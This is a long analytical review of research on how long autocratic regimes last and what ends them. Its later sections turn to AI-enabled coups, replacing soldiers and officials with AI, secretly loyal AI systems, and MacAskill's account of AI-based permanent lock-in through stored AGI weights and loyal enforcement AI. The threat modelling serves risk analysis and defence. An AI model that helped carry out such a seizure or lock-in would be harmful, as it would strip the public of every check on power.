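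Outcomes may also depend on who organises the campaign. *Organizations, Resistance, and Democracy* (Pinckney, Butcher and Braithwaite, 2022) studied resistance campaigns in Africa between 1990 and 2015. Campaigns that included trade unions, religious organisations and professional bodies led to more democracy two or three years later, while the presence of political parties helped much less. Parties often support democracy only until they win power. In Zambia, the unions helped the Movement for Multi-Party Democracy take power in 1991 under Frederick Chiluba, a former union leader, but the new government and the unions soon became opponents. Unions and churches don't expect to govern, and they can still organise protests after the old ruler has gone.

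These findings may describe a period that has ended. *Only a Moment in Time* (Dahl, Gleditsch and colleagues, 2026) examines pro-democracy campaigns from 1900 to 2019 and lets their estimated effect vary from year to year. It finds that campaigns made a transition to democracy more likely only from the early 1980s to the mid-2010s, with the effect peaking just before 2000. To test whether a few famous cases produced this pattern, the paper changes the results of randomly chosen campaigns. The peak noticeably flattened only after more than 20 successes were changed to failures. The later decline is less certain, because changing about ten failures to successes would remove most of it.

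The team could not explain the change by the protests' location, size or diversity, or by how violently governments responded. Governments in the 2010s, for example, used less physical repression against protests on average than those in the 1980s. A more likely explanation is that foreign governments became less willing to abandon friendly dictators, and that dictators found other patrons such as China. This resembles Goemans's explanation for why coup leaders held elections after the Cold War.

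Dahl and colleagues examined mobilization in general, so their result doesn't directly contradict the earlier one about coups. Dahl and Gleditsch found similar patterns during and after the Cold War. But splitting the data at the end of the Cold War groups the 1980s, when mobilization was becoming effective, with the 1950s, so the comparison could easily miss a change that began around 1980 and ended around 2014. Events since 2014 are discouraging. After Myanmar's coup in February 2021, enormous crowds protested, but the army killed hundreds of people within months and stayed in power.

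### One ruler, ten or a hundred

In the Cognitive Revolution podcast interview *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Davidson said that after an AI-enabled coup, rule by ten people would be better than rule by one, and rule by a hundred would be better again, though still bad. He reasoned that a larger group contains more moral views, with more room for compromise between them, and that its members have to discuss decisions, which gives reasonable positions a better chance. He also said the selection for psychopaths is slightly less intense in a larger group.

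The argument from moral views depends on how the group makes decisions. Suppose one in ten potential rulers cares strongly about the welfare of people outside the ruling group, and rulers are chosen at random. A single ruler has a 10 per cent chance of being such a person, and a group of ten has a 65 per cent chance of including at least one. If the group votes, however, the chance that such people form a majority is only about one in 7,000, so a single ruler chosen at random would be better. The larger group does better if its members bargain, since a minority that cares intensely about outsiders may win concessions from members who are merely indifferent to them.

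Ruling groups are also rarely chosen at random. Ten people whom a leader has chosen for their loyalty may all hold the same moral view. Adding members makes a group more diverse only if they have some independent source of power, such as command of a different military service, and even that can fail to protect the public. Argentina's junta divided power among the army, navy and air force, but an official commission documented nearly 9,000 disappearances under military rule.

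The Soviet Union is a fairer test of going from one ruler to several, because the party and the police stayed in place when Stalin died in March 1953. Within weeks his successors announced an amnesty that freed about 1.2 million prisoners. They had the police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, shot that December, but mass terror did not return. When they removed Khrushchev in 1964, he retired on a pension. This supports Davidson's conclusion more than his reasons for it. Stalin's successors had all served him, so they hardly represented a wide range of moral views, but they shared a strong interest in making sure that none of them could kill the others.

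Deliberation has a mixed record. In May 1989 the leaders of the Chinese Communist Party disagreed about whether to impose martial law on protesters in Beijing. Zhao Ziyang, the party's general secretary, opposed it, but the hardliners won with the backing of Deng Xiaoping and other party elders. The army killed hundreds of people, possibly more, and Zhao spent the rest of his life under house arrest. Zhao was powerful and was able to argue for a milder response, but Deng and the elders had more power and did not have to accept his view. Weeks's finding about civilian party elites is the best evidence that discussion helps, and it applies where colleagues can punish a leader for a bad decision.

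No study appears to test the claim about psychopathy, and diagnosing dead dictators from their biographies is a poor substitute. The logic is sound, but the effect could be small. If 1,000 people competed for power and the most ruthless always won, a single winner would be more ruthless than everyone else. A winning group of ten would be, on average, more ruthless than 99.5 per cent of the competitors, and a group of one hundred more ruthless than 95 per cent. In real contests, luck and holding the right office also help people win, which would weaken the selection for ruthlessness whatever the size of the group.

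A larger group is also more likely to contain at least one extreme person. If one potential ruler in ten would kill colleagues to rule alone, a group of ten has a 65 per cent chance of including such a person. That matters little if the others can stop a takeover, as Beria's colleagues did when they feared one. If they can't, the group may eventually be replaced by a single ruler. A hundred rulers would find it harder than ten to meet secretly and agree on a response, so a larger group is not always better at defending itself.

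The record therefore moderately supports preferring several rulers to one, provided that they can remove each other. There is very little support for preferring a hundred rulers to ten, because the studies of personalist rule don't compare groups of those sizes, and in selectorate theory both groups are small enough for private rewards to sustain them.

### Broad parties that repress and endure

A broad base of support can also prolong a harsh regime. Kiflemariam and Knutsen (2026), in *Coalitions of Regime Supporters and Regime Survival*, summarise research on the groups whose support helped regimes survive between 1789 and 2020. A group counts, even if it takes no part in government, when losing its support would substantially raise the chance that the regime falls. An otherwise average regime with one such group had about a 10 per cent chance of breaking down in a given year, compared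 with less than 4 per cent for a regime with ten or more. The pattern also held among autocracies alone. Having more supporting groups seemed to protect regimes against popular uprisings, but not against coups or self-coups.

If these rates stayed constant, the narrow regime would last 10 years on average and the broad one at least 25. The broad regime would have to be less than 40 per cent as severe as the narrow one to do less total harm in a country of the same size. This comparison overstates the case against broad regimes, because another dictatorship may replace the narrow regime and continue the harm.

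China shows that wide membership and severe repression can go together. The Communist Party has about 100 million members, and researchers estimate that it has detained a million or more people in Xinjiang since 2017, mostly Uyghurs. Very few party members have any say over that policy, and the leadership could replace almost any of them. In selectorate theory, this makes China a regime with a large selectorate and a small ruling coalition, the combination that should make supporters most loyal and leaders least generous. Counting party members would make such a regime look broad, even though the number of people who could stop its leader may be closer to ten.

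## How long concentrated power has lasted and what ended it

Regimes with narrow support have tended to fall sooner than regimes with broad support. Dividing one by a regime's yearly exit rate gives its expected duration in years. This works less well for very durable regimes, because an exit rate of 0.1 per cent gives 1,000 years, and nobody can forecast politics that far ahead. A ranking is easier to defend if it counts only the years within a fixed horizon, such as the next century.

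### Turning an exit rate into years of rule

Let h be the exit rate and T the horizon in years. A new regime rules in the first year, reaches the second with probability 1 − h, reaches the third with probability (1 − h)², and so on. Adding these probabilities over T years gives the expected years of rule:

(1 − (1 − h)^T) / h

| Yearly exit rate | Expected years within 100 | Expected years within 1,000 |
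|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 10 |
| 1% | 63 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 95 | 632 |

Measured over a century, a regime with an exit rate of 0.1 per cent counts as only one and a half times as durable as one with a rate of 1 per cent, but measured over a thousand years, it counts as more than six times as durable. The choice of time horizon hardly affects comparisons between short-lived juntas but matters a great deal for near-permanent rule, such as AI-based lock-in.

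The formula assumes a constant exit rate, but rulers are usually most at risk when they are new. According to Dahl and Gleditsch, fewer than 70 per cent of coup leaders are still in power after one year, fewer than half after two years and fewer than a quarter after six. If we treat these limits as exact figures, the exit rate is about 30 per cent a year for the first two years and about 16 per cent a year for the next four.

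The rate can fall like this even if no ruler becomes more secure, because the weakest regimes fall first. Suppose half of all new regimes have an annual exit rate of 19 per cent and the other half a rate of 1 per cent. After ten years, nearly nine in ten of the surviving regimes are durable ones, and the overall exit rate has dropped from 10 per cent to about 3 per cent. Putting the initial average of 10 per cent into the formula gives 10 years of rule in the next century, but the correct answer is 34, since the fragile regimes average 5 years and the durable ones 63. Anyone unsure which kind of regime a seizure will produce should therefore average the years of rule, not the exit rates.

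Regimes also end in clusters. Geddes (1999), in *What Do We Know About Democratization After Twenty Years?*, found that 4 per cent of single-party regimes ended between 1985 and 1989, and 26 per cent in the following five years, as the Cold War ended. A long-run average combines decades when such regimes rarely ended with a few years when many did.

### Leaders fall more often than regimes

The Islamist extremists who assassinated Egypt's president Anwar Sadat in 1981 hoped to end his regime. Hosni Mubarak, another officer from Sadat's inner circle, took over, and the regime lasted almost thirty more years. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) found that only about 45 per cent of leadership changes in autocracies after the Second World War brought down the regime, and fewer than a quarter of all leadership changes led to democracy.

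Autocrats held power for about seven years on average. The median regime lasted 14 years, and the median unbroken period of autocracy, measured by Polity scores, lasted 28. Autocracy can outlast a regime because one autocratic regime can replace another, as happened in Bolivia. General René Barrientos seized power there in 1964 and governed with populist officers and civilian groups. After he died in 1969, a junta of senior commanders took over, and in 1971 Colonel Hugo Banzer replaced it with his personal rule. Geddes and colleagues count these as three regimes, and no democratic government held power between them.

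If the chance of ending is the same every year, a median duration of m years implies a yearly chance of 1 − 0.5^(1/m). That is 4.8 per cent for regimes and 2.4 per cent for periods of autocracy. Over a century, a regime would be expected to last 21 years and a period of autocracy 37. The regime figure suits questions about how long one group keeps control, while the figure for periods of autocracy is closer to what matters for citizens, who gain little when one dictatorship replaces another.

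Leaders who seize power often lose it to someone else who seizes it. Between 1945 and 2015, according to *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival*, 158 of the 308 leaders who entered office irregularly (51 per cent) also left irregularly, compared with 14.5 per cent of those who entered by regular means. A coup leader's short time in office is therefore weak evidence that unchecked rule will be short.

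Leaders who get around term limits tend to stay in power much longer. *After Putin* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz 2022) identifies thirteen authoritarian leaders who extended or removed their term limits between 1992 and 2009. Twelve stayed for at least another decade or died in office. The other, Zine el-Abidine Ben Ali of Tunisia, fell to an uprising seven years later. His was the only one of the thirteen regimes to give way to democracy. However, these leaders had already overcome any resistance they faced. About half of all attempts to get around term limits between 1975 and 2018 failed, according to research by Kristin McKie cited in *After Putin*.

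### Military, personalist, party and royal rule

Geddes compared how long different types of dictatorship lasted after 1945. The last two columns below give a yearly exit rate, calculated from the share of dictatorships that ended in an average five-year period, and the years of rule that rate implies.

| Type of regime | Average length of those that had ended by 1998 | Share ending in five years | Yearly exit rate | Expected years within 100 |
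|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 8.8 years | 35% | 8.3% | 12 |
| Personalist | 15.1 years | 20% | 4.4% | 23 |
| Single-party | 22.7 years | 8% | 1.7% | 49 |

Unlike the exit rate, the average for single-party regimes leaves out the half that were still in power in 1998, which had by then lasted 35 years on average.

Geddes's figures overstate how long military regimes last, because they leave out dictatorships that lasted less than three years, most of which were military. The later dataset by Geddes and colleagues includes short-lived regimes and puts the exit rate for military rule at about 13 per cent a year, which gives an expected 8 years in power within a century. That is a better starting point for a junta that has just taken power, since nobody knows whether it will survive its first three years. The same dataset gives monarchies an exit rate of about 2 per cent a year, or an expected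 43 years within a century, but that estimate rests on only twelve collapses.

Geddes uses a game between two factions of an army to explain why juntas are fragile. The faction that wants to govern gets a payoff of 5 if the whole army takes power and 4 if the whole army stays in the barracks. The other faction has the reverse preferences. If the first faction acts alone and fails, it gets −20. Both factions care far more about staying together than about who governs, so when quarrels inside a junta threaten to split the army, most officers would rather give up power.

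Unlike military officers, factions in a ruling party cannot return to the barracks if they lose power. In Geddes's second game, a rival faction gets a payoff of 8 if it shares office with the leader's faction, 3 if the leader excludes it while the party still governs, and 0 if the party loses power, so even an excluded faction prefers to keep the party in power. The payoffs are only illustrative, but the economic record fits the argument. In the year before military regimes fell, income per person grew by 0.4 per cent on average. It shrank by 0.5 per cent before personalist regimes fell and by about 4 per cent before single-party regimes did, which suggests that it took a much worse crisis to dislodge a party.

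### What removed rulers

Coups account for about two-thirds of autocrats' forced exits in Svolik's data, and popular uprisings come second, as Dahl and Gleditsch note.

The pattern changes for rulers who survive long enough to purge their rivals. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz examined how non-monarchs with at least twenty years in power left office after the Cold War.

| Leaders with 20 or more years in power | Died in office | Fell to a revolt | Fell to a coup | Democracy within a year |
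|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 31% | 24% | 10% | 24% |
| Personalist | 40% | 20% | Under 10% | 20% |
| Personalist, aged 65 or over | 50% | — | — | 8% |

Civil wars removed another 13 per cent of the long-serving personalist leaders. When leaders of any type left after twenty years or more, the same regime continued in 45 per cent of cases and a new autocracy replaced it in 31 per cent. Democracy followed in 48 per cent of cases when leaders had ruled for less than twenty years, twice the rate for longer-serving leaders. These percentages are based on few leaders, and 8 per cent could be a single country out of twelve. Still, they suggest that waiting for an entrenched ruler to leave is a poor way to restore democracy. Repression tended to ease in the five years after the ruler left, perhaps because it had risen so much in the ruler's last years.

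A ruler's death in office is especially unlikely to bring down a regime. In *When Dictators Die*, Kendall-Taylor contrasts it with most other changes of leader, which create openings for regime change. Officials who owe their positions to the dead ruler have good reason to agree quickly on a successor who will keep them in place. In an interview for Meduza's *A very grim portrait* (2023), Erica Frantz said that even personalist regimes survive a leader's death about 80 per cent of the time.

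That seems to contradict Geddes, who found that only four of 51 personalist regimes lasted more than a short time after the dictator's death or removal. But Geddes included leaders who fell in coups and revolts, which often destroy the regime too, and required the regime to last for some time under a successor. The 51 regimes also include eight that were still in power in 1998, some under their original leaders. Frantz's figure is the better guide to what happens just after a natural death, while Geddes's shows that the successor may not last. In Portugal, Marcello Caetano succeeded António Salazar, and the regime fell six years later.

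Sudden deaths may have a different effect. *Hit or Miss?* (Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, 2009) compared assassinations of leaders with serious attempts that failed. Luck largely determines whether an attempt succeeds, so the comparison is close to a natural experiment. A transition to democracy was 13 percentage points more likely after an autocrat's assassination than after a failed attempt. Part of that gap could come from crackdowns by rulers who survived. But an ageing ruler's allies can also arrange the succession in advance, which they can't easily do when the ruler dies without warning.

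### How regimes ended

How a regime ends is closely related to what replaces it. Geddes and colleagues classify coups, uprisings, insurgencies and invasions as coerced endings, and lost elections and rule changes by insiders as uncoerced ones. Fewer than one in five coerced endings led to democracy, compared with nearly three-quarters of uncoerced ones. Force ended more than 80 per cent of personalist regimes and more than 60 per cent of dominant-party regimes. Military regimes more often left power without being forced out.

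Regimes that only force can remove may also leave behind the worst conditions for democracy, so these figures don't show that force itself prevents it. Personalist rulers hold on to power partly because they fear punishment. In the same data, 69 per cent of them faced exile, prison or death after losing power, compared with 37 per cent of leaders of dominant-party regimes. Even when their regimes gave way to democracy, only 36 per cent of personalist leaders escaped all three fates, compared with 80 per cent of dominant-party leaders.

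Foreign armies have rarely ended a dictatorship by themselves. Geddes and colleagues attribute the end of three of the roughly 226 autocratic regimes that fell between 1946 and 2010 to foreign occupation: the Dominican Republic in 1965, Afghanistan in 2001 and Iraq in 2003. They separately classify cases where foreign troops fought alongside a domestic opposition, so the count understates how often outside force mattered. It also leaves out the pressure that foreign patrons exert by withdrawing support, as the Soviet Union did in eastern Europe.

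### Recoveries that came quickly

Democracies that slide into autocracy often recover within a few years. In a policy brief from January 2025, V-Dem counts 99 episodes of autocratization that began in democracies between 1900 and 2023. Democracy broke down in roughly 80 per cent of them, and in 46 per cent of all episodes it broke down and then returned, which V-Dem calls a U-turn. The decline typically stopped within about four years and began to reverse within about six.

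Some larger figures include declines that began under autocracy. *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) found 98 turnarounds between 1900 and 2022, and 93 per cent of them restored or exceeded the country's earlier level of democracy. Slides by Nord update the count to 102 turnarounds in 198 episodes of autocratization, or 52 per cent. That share is not the chance of regaining democracy, because it also counts harsh dictatorships that became harsher and then returned to their old level.

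V-Dem warns that recovery becomes "close to impossible" after ten years of autocratization. With the possible exception of Bolivia, no democracy has returned to its earlier level in a U-turn after an episode lasting more than a decade. If the exit rate really fell almost to zero by then, ordinary autocratization would be nearly as permanent as lock-in.

The definition of a U-turn explains much of this result. Recovery must begin within five years of the end of the decline and be closely linked to it. Nord and colleagues therefore exclude Ghana, where Jerry Rawlings took power in a coup at the end of 1981 and democratization began in 1992. They also treat Augusto Pinochet's rule in Chile, which lasted more than sixteen years before democracy returned in 1990, as a durable dictatorship rather than part of a U-turn. The ten-year limit is good evidence that quick recoveries start early, but it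 does not show that older dictatorships can't end.

### Recoveries that did not last

Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025), in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, count a country's return to democracy as enduring if its score on V-Dem's electoral democracy index fell by no more than 0.05 over the next five years. Most returns to democracy before 1994 met this standard. Only two of the 21 since then did, in Mali and Malawi, and both countries stopped being democracies in the sixth year.

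The paper gives the recent success rate as 10.5 per cent, which doesn't quite match its own count of two out of 21, or 9.5 per cent. Leaving out the five recoveries that were too recent to judge gives two out of 16, or 12.5 per cent. More importantly, a fall of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 can be fairly small. A country could fail the test and still hold competitive elections, so the result does not mean that nine in ten recovering countries became dictatorships again.

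Later events support the general warning. V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) lists 44 countries that were becoming more autocratic in 2025, and in 20 of them the decline had reversed an earlier move towards democracy. V-Dem's January 2025 brief cited Zambia as a recent example of recovery, but the 2026 report uses it to illustrate how fragile such U-turns can be.

Relapses matter for the ranking because the formula for years of rule counts only the first period of concentrated power. Suppose such rule has a 10 per cent chance of ending each year. Without relapses, the expected time under concentrated rule in the next century is 10 years. If the country has a 2 per cent chance of relapsing each year after a recovery, the expected time rises to about 24 years. With a 10 per cent chance of relapse, it exceeds 50 years, even though each period still lasts 10 years on average.

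### Damage that remains after power is returned

After a ruler leaves office, allies may still control institutions that the new government needs. In Poland, the Law and Justice party filled the Constitutional Tribunal with loyalists after it won power in 2015. When it lost its majority in 2023, the tribunal and a president allied with the party obstructed the new government's attempts to undo Law and Justice's changes. Another candidate backed by the party won the presidency in June 2025. Bianchi and colleagues point out that removing loyalists through proper procedures is slow, while ignoring the rules to remove them weakens the rule of law that reformers want to restore.

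New governments may also find the old powers useful. Hakainde Hichilema had been in prison under Zambia's previous president and promised to restore democracy after winning the 2021 election. His government decriminalised criticism of the president, but as public frustration grew, it stopped opposition parties from organising and introduced an intrusive cybercrime law.

Geddes was more optimistic in 1999. She found that the amnesties or electoral rules outgoing military rulers had often negotiated to favour their side mattered less over time than people had expected, except in Chile. Chile's 1980 constitution, written under Pinochet, kept unelected senators in the legislature until 2006, and an amended version remained in force after voters rejected replacements in 2022 and 2023. Geddes's optimism may partly reflect when the transitions happened, since the governments she studied mostly democratized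 when foreign support for democracy was growing, while more recent reformers have had less outside help.

Coups can also leave a country poorer long after military rule ends. In *Political Man on Horseback*, Erik Meyersson (2016) compared successful coups with failed ones to separate the effect of a coup from the troubles that led to it. When coups overthrew democracies, income per person grew about 1 to 1.3 percentage points more slowly each year over the following decade. Slower growth of that size would leave people roughly 10 to 12 per cent poorer after ten years than they would otherwise have been, and a return to normal growth would not close the gap. The effect of coups against autocracies was uncertain.

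These losses belong in a ranking too. Suppose a regime has a severity of 0.6 and lasts ten years, and people remain worse off by 0.1 for the next twenty. If the population stays constant, the regime causes 6 units of harm and its aftermath adds 2, or a third more. If the regime had lasted a hundred years, the same aftermath would add only about 3 per cent.

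## Which historical findings hold when AI replaces people

The historical findings come from regimes that needed soldiers to fight for them, officials to carry out their orders and workers to pay taxes. A finding carries over to an AI-enabled seizure of power only if the mechanism behind it would still operate. A transfer test for each finding involves identifying that mechanism, judging whether AI would remove it, weaken it or leave it intact, and stating what evidence would show the judgment to be right or wrong.

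Military regimes have ended at a rate of about 13 per cent a year. Geddes attributes their fragility to officers who would rather return to the barracks than split the army. A robot army under a single command has no factions, so the 13 per cent rate would be a poor forecast for a general who controlled such an army. The rate might still apply to a general who relied on human officers and used AI only to read opponents' messages.

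### Limited AI and AI that replaces nearly all staff

Limited AI makes existing methods of taking and keeping power more effective. Forethought expects that people with exclusive access to strong AI systems could use them to plan political strategy, produce propaganda and find weak points in constitutional safeguards, which would help an ordinary coup or a gradual takeover. Longview Philanthropy thinks rich countries may already be able to watch almost everyone. A ruler with these tools still needs people to make arrests and run ministries, so most historical findings should hold, even if the rates change.

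Advanced AI here means AI that can replace nearly all of those people. Forethought said in April 2025 that its three risk factors all required AI far beyond what existed then. Two of these factors, singular and secret loyalties, also require armies and governments to deploy such systems.

By late 2026, AI was very good at work that a computer can check and noticeably weaker at other work. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report the time horizon of public models for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes in half of its attempts. It had reached as much as 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and it was doubling about every 3.6 months. Models did less well on tasks that need judgment, such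 as designing new evaluations. METR's staff asked them to do this and found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Running a ministry is probably more like designing an evaluation than like fixing a bug.

Work inside companies is also messier than a test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would put real work about a year and a half behind the tests at METR's pace. It would lag further behind the tests if horizons in real work grow more slowly, as Naam finds they do.

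AI research may be the first field to need very few people. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that AI had roughly doubled the speed of AI progress at the company. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) now expects full automation of AI research sooner, but considers a self-sustaining acceleration afterwards "far from inevitable", because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress. Outsiders may find it hard to tell how far automation has gone, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

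No government can yet run an army or a civil service without people, so the historical record is still a reasonable guide to an attempt to seize power now. It may first stop applying inside AI companies, where the engineers who could refuse an order are closest to being replaceable.

Coups against dictators usually lead to another dictatorship because the winners want to keep power. This finding seems likely to hold however capable AI becomes, since AI gives the winners no new reason to give power up.

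### Soldiers and officials who can refuse

Coups and self-coups have both failed when soldiers or officials refused to cooperate. Replacing those people with AI (coalition substitution) would remove that protection, but possibly not until almost all of them had been replaced.

Suppose each person a plan requires has an independent 1 per cent chance of refusing to take part or exposing it.

| People the plan requires | Chance that at least one refuses or exposes it |
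|---|---|
| 1,000 | Over 99.99% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 1 | 1% |

Automating nine-tenths of the posts still leaves a 63 per cent chance that someone objects. Most of the protection disappears when the last hundred people are replaced. A thousand copies of one AI system are closer to one person than to a thousand in this calculation, because copies with the same training will tend to make the same decision. But if that system reliably refuses illegal orders, every copy refuses, and a ruler can't search among them for the few that would comply.

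Singh's account of coups shows that real soldiers do not decide independently, so a single refusal may change nothing. A small automated force could also matter more than its size suggests. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. If human soldiers see that part of the army will never waver, they may conclude that resistance is hopeless and stay in their barracks. The human majority would then offer little protection, even though AI had not replaced it.

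One could check whether this mechanism is weakening by counting how many people must consent before armed units act and how many independent suppliers provide the AI those units use. Testing whether military AI refuses plainly illegal orders would be more informative.

Selectorate theory's data also cover only rulers who needed some supporters. By the theory's logic, which still holds, a ruler who could replace them all with AI would not have to pay anyone and would have no political reason to provide clean water. This prediction is uncertain because it goes beyond the data. AI could also make the country so rich that a ruler who cared only slightly about the public would still pay for clean water.

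### Foreign pressure and legitimacy

Western governments could push coup leaders towards elections in the 1990s because many of those leaders could not pay their soldiers without aid. A leader with robot forces would not need money for soldiers' salaries, but would still need electricity and spare parts. Foreign governments would have even less leverage over a leader who seized power in the United States, the leading AI power, because it receives no development aid and many countries would depend on its technology. However, Goldsmith's analysis suggests that aid did little to bring about elections after self-coups, so a US president who carried one out would be free of only a weak constraint.

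Smaller countries might face more foreign pressure than before. If a government rents the AI that collects its taxes, the foreign supplier could stop the service in a day, much faster than donors can make a regime run out of money. Mali's junta found another patron when Western governments turned against it, and a junta that needed AI could try to find another supplier. It could also keep running any model it had already downloaded, as long as it had the chips. Useful evidence would be whether suppliers suspend service after the next few coups, and whether the new rulers change course in response.

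*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* proposes spreading data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries. Other countries would then keep some leverage even over the leading power, because anyone who seized control there would need factories abroad.

New rulers have also held elections to persuade other officers and the public to accept them. With AI soldiers, they would no longer need to persuade the officers. The public would still matter as long as it could make trouble, and it matters most to elected leaders who take power gradually, because they rely on a popular mandate to do so. With limited AI, rulers may still need consent but find it easier to manufacture. If a ruler who no longer feared anyone still held elections and risked losing them, that would be good evidence that legitimacy matters to rulers for reasons other than security.

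### Safety after losing office

Suppose a ruler cares only about avoiding prison or death, and is safe in office unless removed by force. Miller's figures put the risk of prison or death at 2 per cent after a regular exit and 36.6 per cent after an irregular one. Leaving voluntarily is then the better choice whenever the chance of forced removal is above 5.5 per cent (2 divided by 36.6).

Coup leaders have lost power at a rate of about 30 per cent a year in their first two years, often by force, so many had good reason to negotiate a way out. If loyal AI cut the chance of forced removal to 1 per cent, a ruler concerned only with safety would have better reason to stay. Real rulers also care about wealth and status, so this comparison is only illustrative. Fear of what happens after losing power can make rulers cling to office, but it can also make them negotiate if they expect to be forced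 out. Reliable AI protection would remove only the reason to negotiate.

An amnesty would therefore work best early, while the ruler still depended on people who might switch sides.

### Strikes and protest

Mass protest has put pressure on rulers by stopping the economy and by forcing soldiers to choose whether to shoot. AI could break a strike only by doing the strikers' work, and physical labour is the main obstacle. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, which might fall below $1 with mass production, but it adds that matching people at every task would take significant technical progress. Until then, the power to strike would pass to the workers who are hardest to replace, so a few thousand electricians and dockers might have more leverage than a million office staff.

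Limited AI affects protest sooner. Longview warns that it could greatly reduce the cost of monitoring political opponents, from protesters to judges. A government that can identify the organisers of a march may arrest fifty people the night before and avoid firing on the crowd. The historical link between mass resistance and killings would then weaken, and a low death toll would be an even weaker sign of freedom than it is now.

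It will be hard to tell how much of any change AI caused. Dahl and colleagues found that the benefit of pro-democracy campaigns had faded by the mid-2010s, well before AI could have been responsible. Better evidence would come from studying particular strikes, for example by checking whether a port kept working after its staff walked out.

### Rivals and the ruler's death

Most autocrats who are forced from power are removed by coups, which require colleagues who command their own troops. The threat of a coup remains when AI replaces those troops if the army and air force have separate AI systems under separate commanders, but it disappears if the ruler controls every system.

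The exit rate could rise while AI is replacing people, even if it later falls close to zero. In the earlier example of a ruler who takes power in small steps, each colleague accepted every loss because rebellion was always the worse bet. Now suppose the ruler announces that robots will replace a colleague's troops next year. Rebelling today still has a 60 per cent chance of saving a position worth 100, while waiting leaves the colleague with almost nothing. Officers who expect to be replaced therefore have a strong reason to act first. New rivals could also appear among the engineers who can retrain the systems that guard the ruler.

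A ruler's natural death has seldom ended a regime, because officials quickly agree on a successor. Limited AI hardly changes this. Advanced AI could remove much of the remaining risk, because a ruler's AI systems could keep following the same instructions after the ruler dies.

### The argument for AI-based lock-in

A regime's yearly risk of losing power is roughly the sum of the separate risks it faces. Suppose the total is 5 per cent a year, made up of 3 percentage points from rivals inside the regime, 1 from uprisings, 0.5 from the ruler's death and 0.5 from foreign powers. If AI eliminated only the risk from rivals, expected rule would rise from 20 years to 50. If it eliminated everything except the foreign risk, expected rule would be 200 years. Anyone who predicts near-permanent rule therefore has to explain how each risk disappears.

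In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher William MacAskill summarises the argument of *AGI and Lock-in* by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do nearly any intellectual work people can. MacAskill imagines a country, company or alliance that dominates the world after AGI arrives and wants to keep some constitution in force forever.

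The dominant power first preserves its goals by training an AGI to understand the constitution and to treat enforcing it as its purpose. It stores copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned, in several places so that no single accident can destroy them all. Later versions might drift as they learn, so the dominant power periodically reloads the original to check them. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant by the US Constitution.

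The next element is loyal enforcement by police and military AI systems, which obey the constitution, watch for any attempt to build rival systems that don't, and refer unclear cases to the original AGI. This guards against mutinous officers and crowds.

The succession crisis also disappears, because software does not age. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s training a close imitation of himself and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Medicine that stopped ageing would have a similar effect. New generations might not resist either, since most new minds would probably be AI systems whose makers chose their preferences.

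The last risk is an outside rival, which a power that dominates the world does not have. Lock-in could also happen inside one country if that country later became dominant or could keep a stable share of world power. Keeping a stable share is easier if technology lets a country defend itself with far fewer resources than an attacker needs.

A new ruler would not need all of this on the first day. MacAskill describes a government that is secure for 10 years, uses them to secure the next 20, and uses those to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the government had a 10 per cent chance of falling in each of these lengthening periods, it would have a 48 per cent chance of surviving the first seven, which span 1,270 years. With a 10 per cent chance of falling every decade, its chance of lasting that long would be less than two in a million. Even with lengthening periods,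 the government would eventually fall if the risk in each stayed at 10 per cent. To have a real chance of lasting for ever, its risk per period must also keep shrinking. If the risk halved each time, from 10 per cent to 5, then 2.5 and so on, the government would have about an 81 per cent chance of never falling.

### Objections to lock-in

A ruler who replaces soldiers with machines comes to depend on those machines and on whoever makes and maintains them. Chips wear out, data centres need power, and the factories that make replacement chips are spread over several countries. A head of state who buys AI from a company gives that company leverage over the regime. AI systems could also be secretly loyal to someone else, which would threaten a usurper as much as anyone. Checking new systems against a stored original doesn't help if the original was never loyal. A ruler could reduce these risks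 by automating the supply chain too, but each added system could also fail or be disloyal.

Suppose such failures bring down the regime with a probability of 0.5 per cent a year. Its expected rule would then be at most 200 years, so the argument for permanent lock-in would fail. But the regime would be expected to rule for 79 of the next 100 years, compared with 20 at an exit rate of 5 per cent a year. This objection therefore changes very little in a ranking that covers only the next century.

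Rival states are a stronger objection. MacAskill expects one country or alliance to pull far ahead because an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. If that acceleration never comes, several powers will probably remain, and each could attack the others, shelter their exiles or offer their officials a better deal. Each regime might still be able to defend itself at home, though MacAskill concedes that every past period in which defenders had the advantage, such as the age of castles, ended. But a rival doesn't guarantee that a dictatorship falls. Soviet rule lasted through more than forty years of rivalry with the United States.

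On Svolik's account of power-sharing, co-rulers may turn on one another because no court can enforce their bargain. AI could make such bargains enforceable. MacAskill suggests that two countries could give their armed AI systems a treaty to enforce, provided each could inspect the other's systems well enough to trust them. Ten co-rulers might do the same with their own bargain. This would protect them from one another, which could keep the ruling coalition from shrinking to one person. It would also remove the quarrels that have brought down many juntas.

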